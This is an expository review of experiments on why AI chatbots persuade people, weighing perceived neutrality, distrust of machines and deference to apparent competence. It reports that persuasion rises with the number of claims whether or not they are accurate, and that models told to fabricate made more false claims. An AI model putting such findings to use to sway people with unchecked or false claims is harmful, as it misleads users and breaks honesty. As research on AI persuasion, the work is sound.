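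They had also chosen policies that people seldom discuss and aren't divided over, so that readers would be open to persuasion. Few readers of a message about importing prescription drugs will wonder what its author stands to gain. Lu and colleagues, who found people more receptive to AI, used gun control and universal healthcare, topics on which readers are much quicker to suspect the other side.

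### Taking out the facts

The research on debunking started with Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. But the researchers had told participants that the AI was neutral, so its apparent impartiality could have contributed to the effect.

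In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. They told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and another that the exchange was a debate. For other groups, they instructed the chatbot to inform without trying to persuade, or to keep its answers short, which roughly halved their length. In the second experiment, one group got a single message tailored to their belief instead of a conversation. Beliefs fell substantially in all these groups.

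Only forbidding the chatbot to use evidence or reasoning greatly weakened the effect, even though it still told people that their theory was false and tried to persuade them. When participants explained what had convinced them, they also cited factual arguments more than rapport or empathy.

The group that was told the AI would try to change their minds is the most relevant to motive, but it had only 132 people. Costello and colleagues had calculated that groups of 150 would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that halved the effect. They could easily have missed a smaller reduction, such as the 28 percent that DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they told people that ChatGPT favoured the other party. The notice also didn't suggest that anyone would profit. A chatbot that announces it will argue against a conspiracy theory is like a doctor who wants her patient to stop smoking,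 in that it is trying to persuade but has nothing obvious to gain.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, shifted voters' preferences with chatbots that relied mostly on facts and evidence. The voters knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so chatbots can persuade people who are aware of the attempt.

However, a chatbot barred from giving facts and reasons could become worse at conversation generally. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) raise this objection in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. If a believer asks why the official account is right and the chatbot has to dodge the question, the dodging may explain some of the lost persuasion.

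### Counting claims

Another test is to add facts and see whether persuasion rises. In the largest such project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one was "Be as persuasive as you can", and the others told it to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence.

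Models given the basic instruction moved people 8.34 points further than a control group, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.60 points, or 27 percent more. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a technique built on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points.

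Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the claims a fact-checker could look up. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 percent among models whose developers did their final training.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models to be more persuasive. They built a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added about one more claim per conversation, although the researchers had not instructed the second model to favor facts.

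Everyone in these experiments talked to an AI, so the differences between strategies can't come from people trusting machines more than humans. For the same reason, the experiments don't show how much of the 8.34 points depended on trust. A lobbyist using the same words might have persuaded people less.

Arguments can persuade without being good. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Yet inventing things didn't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

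One gap in this view is that even a purely factual argument needs some trust in the speaker. If the chatbot tells the resident that dust at a similar pit stayed below the legal limit, she can't check the figure from home. It can change her mind only if she believes the chatbot wouldn't make it up or leave out the bad months. Labels could make no difference because people trust both the AI and the expert enough, so that result wouldn't show that trust is irrelevant.

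Some evidence also goes against the emphasis on facts. In the second of two experiments, Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction to use information. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. On average, it did not make the models more persuasive. Conversations with more sources and numbers changed people's minds no more than others did, while conversations in which the chatbot challenged or rebutted the person changed them less. The rebuttals may have been a result of people's resistance rather than its cause, since chatbots probably rebut more when someone is stubborn.

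In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 discuss immigration or school teaching with Americans in one of four ways. It sent a general message, sent a tailored one, argued in a six-turn conversation, or conducted a "motivational interview", drawing out the person's own thoughts without offering new information or arguments. All four moved people's views by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more effective than the others. Facts probably don't explain the effect of the motivational interview, since the chatbot supplied none. But these effects were small compared with those in the British experiments, so facts may matter more for larger changes of mind.

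### Contests with human persuaders

If chatbots out-persuade people because they produce facts quickly, a person who could do the same should be equally persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

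The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared (difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

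That fits the view very well, but the slower AI also seemed more human. Participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, while their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points. Nobody had told them who was writing, but getting 294 words in under a second strongly suggests an AI. So slowing the AI changed who seemed to be writing as well as what was written. The better evidence is that humans who made more claims were also more persuasive, and that whether the persuader was an AI made no significant difference once Hackenburg and colleagues took the number of claims into account.

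The results don't show why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it. If so, the number of arguments would persuade them much as a speaker's likeability persuaded Chaiken's uninvolved listeners. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

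*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, and results varied widely from study to study. This is some evidence against any explanation that gives machines a fixed advantage, including one based on neutrality.

A quiz experiment suggests that wording may matter too. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for steering them toward an assigned answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. They chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Claude's use of words like "absolutely" and "completely"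 explained part of its lead. Claude also wrote about five times as much, but length did not clearly explain the lead once the analysis included other features of the language.

This may not apply to politics. In the contest with the debaters, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Confidence may matter more when a question has two possible answers, because there is less to argue about.

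The quiz also provides some of the clearest evidence that beliefs about the speaker matter. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about a point with each question. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues found that these people went along with Claude 72.6 percent of the time before this happened and only 60.5 percent afterwards. The rate barely changed after the same experience with a human persuader. Since Claude had not lost its ability to write arguments, the drop apparently came from what people had learned about who was making them.

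### How two effects can cancel

The label experiments share a more basic limitation, which is that they changed who people thought was speaking without directly changing what they thought the speaker wanted. To most people, an expert who explains why the moon landings were real may seem just as disinterested as a machine. If so, labeling the speaker as an AI would not make it seem more neutral.

Conspiracy believers may be an exception, because distrust of official experts is often part of the theory. An AI should have seemed more neutral to them than an expert, and Boissin and colleagues say that people may see humans as having an agenda. Their result is therefore a stronger test of the no-agenda view than it first appears.

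But what an AI gains by seeming neutral, it could also lose by seeming less knowledgeable. Suppose that people read identical arguments under two labels, and that the points of attitude change come about as follows:

| | "Human expert" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments alone | 8 | 8 |
| Trust in the speaker's knowledge | +4 | +2 |
| Suspicion of a motive | −3 | −1 |
| Total attitude change | 9 | 9 |

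A researcher who compares the totals will find no effect of the label, because two effects cancel out. The AI gains 2 points, more than a fifth of its total influence, because people suspect it less, and loses 2 because they think it knows less. Suppose a third group hears that the quarry company wrote the AI's instructions. If suspicion now subtracts 3 points and trust in the AI's knowledge still adds 2, the total drops to 7. Since nothing else has changed, the drop shows the effect of motive.

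The two effects need not match exactly. If an AI gained 2 points by seeming neutral and lost 3 by being a machine, it would end up 1 point behind, which is almost exactly the difference Gallegos and colleagues measured.

Liu and colleagues found a pattern like this in their second study, which used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. Quiz takers went along with DeepSeek about as often as with humans. But the analysis suggested that its confident wording and other measured features of its language raised compliance by 3.24 points, while something else about it lowered compliance by 4.58. These estimates are uncertain because the human persuaders came from the earlier study and the analysis was exploratory. They also concern wording rather than motive, but they show that a difference near zero can result from two sizeable effects that offset each other.

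The reply that opposing effects cancel out could explain away any null result. The Boissin and Gallegos studies used different labels, topics and formats, and both found differences close to zero. Strong effects would have had to be nearly equal in both studies to produce this result, whereas weak effects would produce it without any coincidence. Effects could also cancel between people, if some trust machines more and others less. Gallegos and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared people by party, education, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI, though age was an exception.

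Measuring people's suspicions separately would help, but a chatbot's use of facts may itself make it seem neutral. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found that chatbots rely heavily on logic and numbers even in everyday conversations where nobody has asked them to persuade. They suggest that this style may explain both why chatbots are persuasive and why people see them as objective. If they are right, taking out facts also makes a chatbot seem less impartial, so the experiments by Costello and colleagues removed some of the apparent neutrality along with the facts.

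That problem does not arise in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where ChatGPT was instructed in every group to argue for the consensus among economists. The 28 percent loss in persuasive effect shows that beliefs about the speaker matter, at least when someone gives people a reason to be suspicious. But nearly three quarters of the effect remained, as one would expect if the arguments account for most of the persuasion.

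There is also some evidence for the other half of the cancellation, that people find a message less persuasive when they think it comes from a machine. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections persuaded people more when they thought a human expert had written them.

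## The view that chatbots persuade despite distrust of machines

Many people give advice less weight because it comes from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. They may doubt that the machine understands their circumstances, or they may have caught one in a mistake. If algorithm aversion applies to chatbots, a chatbot loses influence when people know what it is, but its arguments are persuasive enough to make up for the loss. The resident who changed her mind about the quarry would then have changed it further if she had thought a person was typing.

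Research on advice in general doesn't settle whether to expect such distrust. MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts a 2015 paper, which found people less forgiving of an AI's errors than of a human's, with a 2019 paper in which people preferred the AI's advice. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile such findings by pooling 163 studies. People preferred an AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred the human, by half a standard deviation on average (*d* = −0.50). Someone defending a belief they have held for years probably wants personal treatment, so aversion seems the better guess.

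### A chatbot posing as a student

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Paul Ballot and three colleagues predicted that an AI label would make a chatbot more persuasive because people would argue back less against a machine, worry less about losing face in front of it, and assume that it was neutral.

The researchers recruited Americans and Britons with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. One group knew they were debating an AI. Another group believed their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To keep up the pretence, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. For both groups, a second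 copy of the model rewrote the replies in a more human tone, so that the wording would not differ systematically between them. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire department.

The prediction failed. In the final sample of 554 people, confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points on a 100-point scale under the human label and by about 7 under the AI label. The difference was 5.88 points (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17), and it didn't depend on which occupation people had heard.

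The chatbot persuaded people even when it was labeled an AI. Of the participants who saw that label, 12 percent ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning that they now doubted the theory, compared with less than 1 percent of the control group. When the chatbot was labeled a human, the figure was 18 percent, which was not reliably higher.

A communication student has no special knowledge of vaccines, so expertise can hardly explain the human's lead. Trustworthiness is a more likely explanation, judging by how participants rated their partners afterwards. They rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human (*d* = −0.52). They also felt more strongly that the AI was forcing an opinion on them and that its replies threatened their self-image, though these differences were about half as large. How much they counterargued did not clearly differ between the two partners.

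### The human seemed more neutral

Ballot and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis like Lu and colleagues'. The human label raised perceived neutrality by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of neutrality was associated with a further drop of 5.65 points in confidence. The indirect effect through neutrality was about 3.9 points, roughly two-thirds of the human label's advantage.

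So perceived neutrality was still associated with persuasion, as the no-agenda view requires, but people saw the supposed human as more neutral than the chatbot. Within the AI group, people who trusted machines more also found the chatbot more neutral and changed their minds more. However, some of the questions about trust in machines, such as whether "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs", came close to asking whether the conversation had gone well.

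In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the AI seemed less biased than the human sources, but those sources included an advocacy group. A student or a trainee social worker has much less to gain than such a group from winning an argument about vaccines. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the AI seemed unusually biased or their invented humans seemed unusually fair. The rewriting may also have contributed, since it made the replies less polite, and people may expect a chatbot to be more polite than a journalist.

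The researchers also excluded and replaced 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who completed the human-label conversation. The people who remained may have been unusually trusting, while the AI group kept its suspicious members. Those excluded resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, and the result held after adjusting for a difference in gender, but these checks don't measure how trusting people were.

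By a rough calculation, including the 87 would cut the human label's lead from about 6 points to 4 if they had changed their minds as much as the AI group did. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, the lead would be under 2 points, too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero. The human label probably did help, but "nearly twice as effective" may overstate the effect.

### An expert, a stranger and ChatGPT

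In *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues gave the same chatbot three identities. They recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that widespread fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Those in the treatment groups talked with ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds. The researchers told each of them that the partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey respondent who disagreed with them.

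*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports that certainty fell under all three labels (expert, fellow respondent and ChatGPT) and that 29 percent of people switched to the accurate version of the belief. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label did not differ significantly from the fellow-respondent label in this way. The paper concludes that the AI label neither helped nor hindered persuasion.

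ChatGPT was not clearly more persuasive than a stranger who disagreed with the participant. This is some evidence against the no-agenda view, because people might suspect such a stranger's motives. The researchers also asked people how objective and how knowledgeable they thought AI was. If apparent neutrality made the chatbot persuasive, the ChatGPT label should have worked better on people who considered AI objective. They found no sign that it did, or that it worked better on people who considered AI knowledgeable. Such a test needs many people to detect a modest difference, so it can't rule out a small contribution from neutrality.

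The experiment only partly supports the idea that distrust of machines handicaps chatbots. Experts have an advantage over strangers whether or not anyone distrusts machines, and both reported comparisons are with the stranger, so they don't directly show that the expert beat ChatGPT. The student in Ballot and colleagues' study did better than the AI, whereas the stranger in Goel and colleagues' study did about as well as the AI. This may be because Goel and colleagues introduced the stranger as an opponent, while Ballot and colleagues gave their humans reasons for the conversation, such as training journalists to discuss complicated topics.

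### Lower marks for the same words

The handicap looks larger when researchers ask people to rate arguments. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write short arguments about imaginary subjects, so that nobody would already have an opinion. In one, Diane shows Robert a post recommending "Celunova", an invented stomach medicine. Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely Robert was to take it. The researchers varied who had supposedly written the post.

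| Supposed author | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| AI trained on data from the field | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

On health, the 199 participants predicted that Robert would react much more favorably to an ordinary citizen than to a medically trained AI. On politics, the citizen's advantage over either AI was not statistically significant. But nobody measured whether the participants changed their own minds, and a participant might expect Robert to ignore an AI while personally finding its argument quite convincing.

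Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), used a similar method with workplace emails. People wrote all the emails, but one group of the 232 participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. Participants judged how likely one employee was to follow another's advice, before and after reading the exchange. The ChatGPT note reduced the change in their judgments by about 7 points, while the sender's reliability made a difference of about 21 points and the argument's strength about 19. The note did not alter how much weight people gave to either. Some of the 7 points may reflect a poor opinion of colleagues who use ChatGPT for their emails rather than distrust of the machine.

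People may also rate text higher with a human label than with an AI label because the human label raises ratings. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) includes comments with no label for comparison. Participants rated the logic of fallacious comments at 2.35 on average without a label, 2.48 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label, so the human label made bad arguments look better while the AI label made little difference. Similarly, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that AI-written advice received higher ratings with an expert label than with no label (*d* = 0.47).

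A human bonus means only that a known chatbot lacks an advantage some people have, which is a weaker claim than that people distrust it. Gallegos and colleagues found a small difference between messages labeled as AI-written and unlabeled ones, which fits the weaker claim, though the unlabeled messages were not a clean baseline. When asked who had written them, 39 percent of readers thought a human had, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

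### Averages over many experiments

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI and human sources equally persuasive overall, which is evidence against a general resistance to machines. AI did worse only at changing what people said they intended to do. The AI sources included robot journalists, virtual influencers and AI doctors, so the average is weak evidence about today's chatbots in particular.

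According to CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, AI influenced people's actual behaviour more than humans did when communication went one way, as in a news report, but not when people could talk back. The university's explanation is that a machine label triggers the machine heuristic, which wears off once people interact with the system. If so, it could help explain why Lu and colleagues found an advantage for AI in a study where participants read a single message, while Ballot and colleagues found the reverse in one where participants had a debate.

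A later review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, covers seven studies up to May 2025, with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans was almost zero (*g* = 0.02, on nearly the same scale as *d*). But this compares texts by different writers, not the same text under different names, so the result could also mean that machines had better arguments but were trusted less. The tie no longer holds for the newest models, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be more persuasive than professional political canvassers and champion debaters.

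Reviews of studies that compare news attributed to AI with news attributed to humans suggest that the AI label is at most a small handicap. Kim and colleagues found that the label slightly reduced credibility, and that the loss was larger when a human had actually written the article. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty for the AI label. Most of the comparable results showed no difference.

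### Why the results conflict

Boissin and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment as Ballot and colleagues, on a wider range of beliefs, and found no effect of the label. The results may differ partly because Boissin's "expert" label didn't specify a human, which made the contrast with the AI weaker. Chance may also have contributed. If the AI label reduced persuasion by a little under 3 points, that would fit within the confidence intervals of both Ballot and Gallegos, although those two studies covered very different topics.

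Ballot and colleagues think the subject of health mattered because people are warier of machines when the stakes are high and personal. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues that fits this explanation. People trusted health information written by a language model more than information written by humans, but trusted it less when the label named an AI. Outside health, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports that a misleading text about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the label named a human or an AI.

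But a health topic alone doesn't reliably produce a handicap. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, gave smokers AI-written messages about risks such as blindness and hip fractures. Smokers found the source less credible when they thought an AI had created the campaign, yet the messages made smoking seem riskier by about the same amount under both labels. The label didn't affect intentions to quit either, but the messages hadn't increased those intentions, so there was no effect for a label to weaken. Perhaps the handicap appears only when a machine contradicts a belief that people care about.

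Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people have grown more suspicious of AI since the earlier experiments, because of disappointing experiences with chatbots and bad press. But *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades, found a modest average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21) that had almost disappeared in the most recent years. Ballot and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis as evidence of greater aversion in health care, so it supports their other explanation but weakens this one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), labeling the chatbot as an AI changed persuasion by only 0.06 points and did not make the chatbot seem more manipulative. Suspicion could still have grown among people who oppose COVID-19 vaccines, even if it has fallen among consumers generally.

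The timing of the questions may explain the neutrality ratings. Participants rated their partner only after it had spent three rounds telling them they were wrong. Both groups had that experience, so disagreement alone can't explain the gap, but people may resent losing an argument to a machine more than to a person. The mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one by Lu and colleagues. People who remained unconvinced for some other reason may have decided afterwards that their partner was biased.

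## The view that people defer to machines because they seem competent

People rely on a calculator because it is almost always right and doing the sum by hand takes longer. They don't wonder what it has to gain from its answer. On this view, the quarry resident treats a chatbot much as she would a calculator. She accepts its figure for dust because she thinks chatbots are good with figures and because looking up the readings herself would take an evening. She never considers whether it has an agenda, so its apparent lack of one can't be what persuades her.

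The main evidence comes from research on automation bias, the habit of following an automated aid instead of checking other information, even when the aid is wrong. It leads to commission errors, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because the computer falsely reports a fire, and omission errors, such as a pilot overlooking a real fire because no alert appears.

### Two errors in a simulated cockpit

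Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), students with a computer aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

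Students still performed better with the aid, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it, according to Skitka in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Relying on the aid was sensible overall, and their mistake was failing to check the gauges. Overestimating the aid's accuracy can't fully explain that mistake, because students estimated that about 82 percent of its recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94 percent.

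Skitka's explanations are mostly about effort and responsibility. People take the easiest route to a decision, and they try less hard when they share a task, whether with a computer or a group. They may also treat the computer as an authority. In the questionnaires, students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and map to the aid made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who thought it made them more accurate (0.59). None of this concerns the motives of the computer or anyone behind it.

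Skitka then tested whether people look at the gauges and dismiss them, or never look at all. She gave 70 other students a written emergency in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. This time she told the students how often each source was right, and the bias disappeared. They generally followed the more accurate source, and when the two were equally accurate they chose each about equally often. So the commission errors probably came from a failure to check the gauges.

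Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message on simulated flights. Yet they said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People's descriptions of how much they trust a machine can therefore predict their behavior poorly.

Nobody profited when a student in these experiments pressed the wrong button, so there was no motive for the students to suspect or rule out. The experiments show that people can rely too much on a machine without thinking about motives, but they can't show that a motive would make no difference if there were one. A cockpit aid also only gives instructions, whereas a chatbot gives reasons and answers objections.

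### What people mean by "objective"

There is some evidence that people credit machines with objectivity as well as accuracy. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, gave 84 people advice that supposedly came either from a human adviser or from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The arguments were the same, but people thought the expert system was more objective and rational than the human adviser.

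"Objective" could mean impartial, like a referee who doesn't care who wins, or consistent, like a thermometer that applies the same method to everyone. The first meaning is about motive and the second is closer to competence. People also found the expert system more *rational*, which suggests that they had the second meaning at least partly in mind. Dijkstra and colleagues concluded that beliefs about computers can persuade users who haven't examined the advice. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) later used a theory of persuasion to explain why people agree with such systems when the systems are wrong.

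People's behaviour also shows a preference for machine advice. In experiments on advice, people usually make an estimate, see someone else's and then revise their own. Researchers calculate the weight given to the advice by dividing the revision by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 60, sees 80 and moves to 70 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found across six experiments that laypeople relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

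The tasks Logg and colleagues used included forecasts and numerical estimates about something participants saw. A human adviser has no obvious reason to mislead anyone in tasks like these, so being disinterested gives a machine little advantage. Participants' preference for algorithms more likely reflects a belief that algorithms are better at numbers. This explanation is also compatible with algorithm aversion in other settings, since people seem to prefer a human when they want personal treatment.

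If competence is what counts, people should respond to information about it in the same way whether the source is a machine or a person. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) tested this with questions about household scenes that participants had to remember. Before answering, participants saw the answer of an AI or human partner that was supposedly right 60% or 80% of the time, though both partners were actually right only half the time. Participants went along more with the partner that had the better reputation, and by about the same amount for the AI as for the human. But they rated the AI as more reliable than the human, relative to their own memory. This difference largely disappeared in a second experiment, which showed how likely each answer was to be right. This suggests that people assume a machine is competent mainly when they lack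 better information.

### The same judgement under another label

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the effect of a machine's answers separately from the effect of labelling them as a machine's. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. The first group chose "sad" 53 percent of the time, when the right figure was 50. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, choosing "sad" 65 percent of the time.

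New participants then judged faces, saw a second judgement of the same faces and could change their minds. Glickman and Sharot varied the real source of the second judgement and what they told participants about it, with 50 people in each of four groups. The table shows the share of disagreements in which participants switched.

| Real source of the second judgement | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a human |
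|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Humans | 31.8% | 11.3% |

People switched two to three times as often when they thought the judgement came from an AI, and the real source mattered much less. Participants who knew they were seeing an AI's judgements also began to choose "sad" more often before they saw its answer, and in the last block of trials they chose it 61 percent of the time.

This effect is far larger than the one Gallegos and colleagues found with policy messages, where the AI and human labels differed by about one point. One reason is probably that participants had only the label to go on. The word "sad" contains no arguments to weigh, unlike a message about student athletes. The human alternative was also just another participant, whereas Gallegos and colleagues used an expert.

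The algorithm's apparent competence is a more likely explanation for the switching than its apparent lack of an agenda, because neither a stranger nor an algorithm gains anything by making faces seem sad. Participants also heard that the algorithm "was trained to perform the task", which is a claim about its ability.

Labelling advice as human or machine-written matters less when people don't need a competent adviser, for example when they want an excuse to lie, which either source can provide. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants reported the result of a die roll and could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty worked about equally well whether a person or a language model had written it, and knowing the source made no difference.

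### When a chatbot keeps being wrong

If people follow chatbots because they seem competent, they should stop when a chatbot keeps making mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with one right answer, and then discussed five of them with an "advisor", GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

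Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment, which had 123 students, but not in the second, which had 128. The fifth question was one participants were unsure about, so about 40 percent would have switched by chance in the first experiment. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was the one each student was most confidently right about. The figures below are the share of participants who ended up agreeing with the chatbot on the fifth question.

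| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confidently right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confidently right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on a chatbot that had been wrong, as the competence view predicts. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when quiz takers caught Claude defending a false answer. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference. (The gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance.)

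People without feedback were still somewhat able to tell the chatbot's true answers from its false ones. They had answered the early questions of the third experiment confidently, and when the chatbot disagreed with them, they accepted 81 percent of its true answers and 48 percent of its false ones. But rejecting some of its answers didn't make them warier of it afterwards. Outside the laboratory, timely feedback is rare. The quarry resident may not find out whether the dust figure was right until the pit has been open for years.

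Deference to a competent-seeming machine can't account for all the persuasion in these experiments. In the third experiment, some students had no conversation and saw only a line stating that, according to "the LLM Assistant", a particular answer was correct. On the last question, 17 percent of these students adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. The 17 percent is a rough estimate of how often people who are sure of their own answer defer to a machine's word alone. The arguments in the conversations presumably explain much of the difference.

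The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, with feedback throughout. Participants were not told which they had, though 94 percent of those who talked to GPT-5 later identified it as an AI. When GPT-5 had been right every time, it persuaded people on the last question 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when it had been right half the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, not a reliable difference. Perhaps people expect a machine to keep performing as it has. But human persuaders also struggled to explain even the right answers convincingly, so they may have been less able to benefit from a good record.

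Other recent experiments also find that people check AI advice poorly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could admit ignorance. Once they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong, they almost stopped doing so. In the versions without payment for accuracy, they gave fewer correct answers than people without the advice, yet were more confident in their answers. Small payments reduced the effect, but much of it remained. The paper suggests that people more readily feel they know enough when they have a fluent answer at hand.

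More detailed advice can make people more compliant without making them better at spotting mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied the amount of detail that came with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8 percent with the first version of the interface to 77.4 percent with a richer one, but the share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent.

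### Telling trust in competence from trust in disinterest

Trust in a source's competence should weaken for different reasons than trust in its disinterest. If the resident trusts the chatbot because it seems to know about dust, she should rely on it less once she finds that its figures were wrong, but she has no reason to care who wrote its instructions. If she trusts it because it seems to have nothing to gain, she should forgive an honest mistake but become wary on learning that the quarry company set it up.

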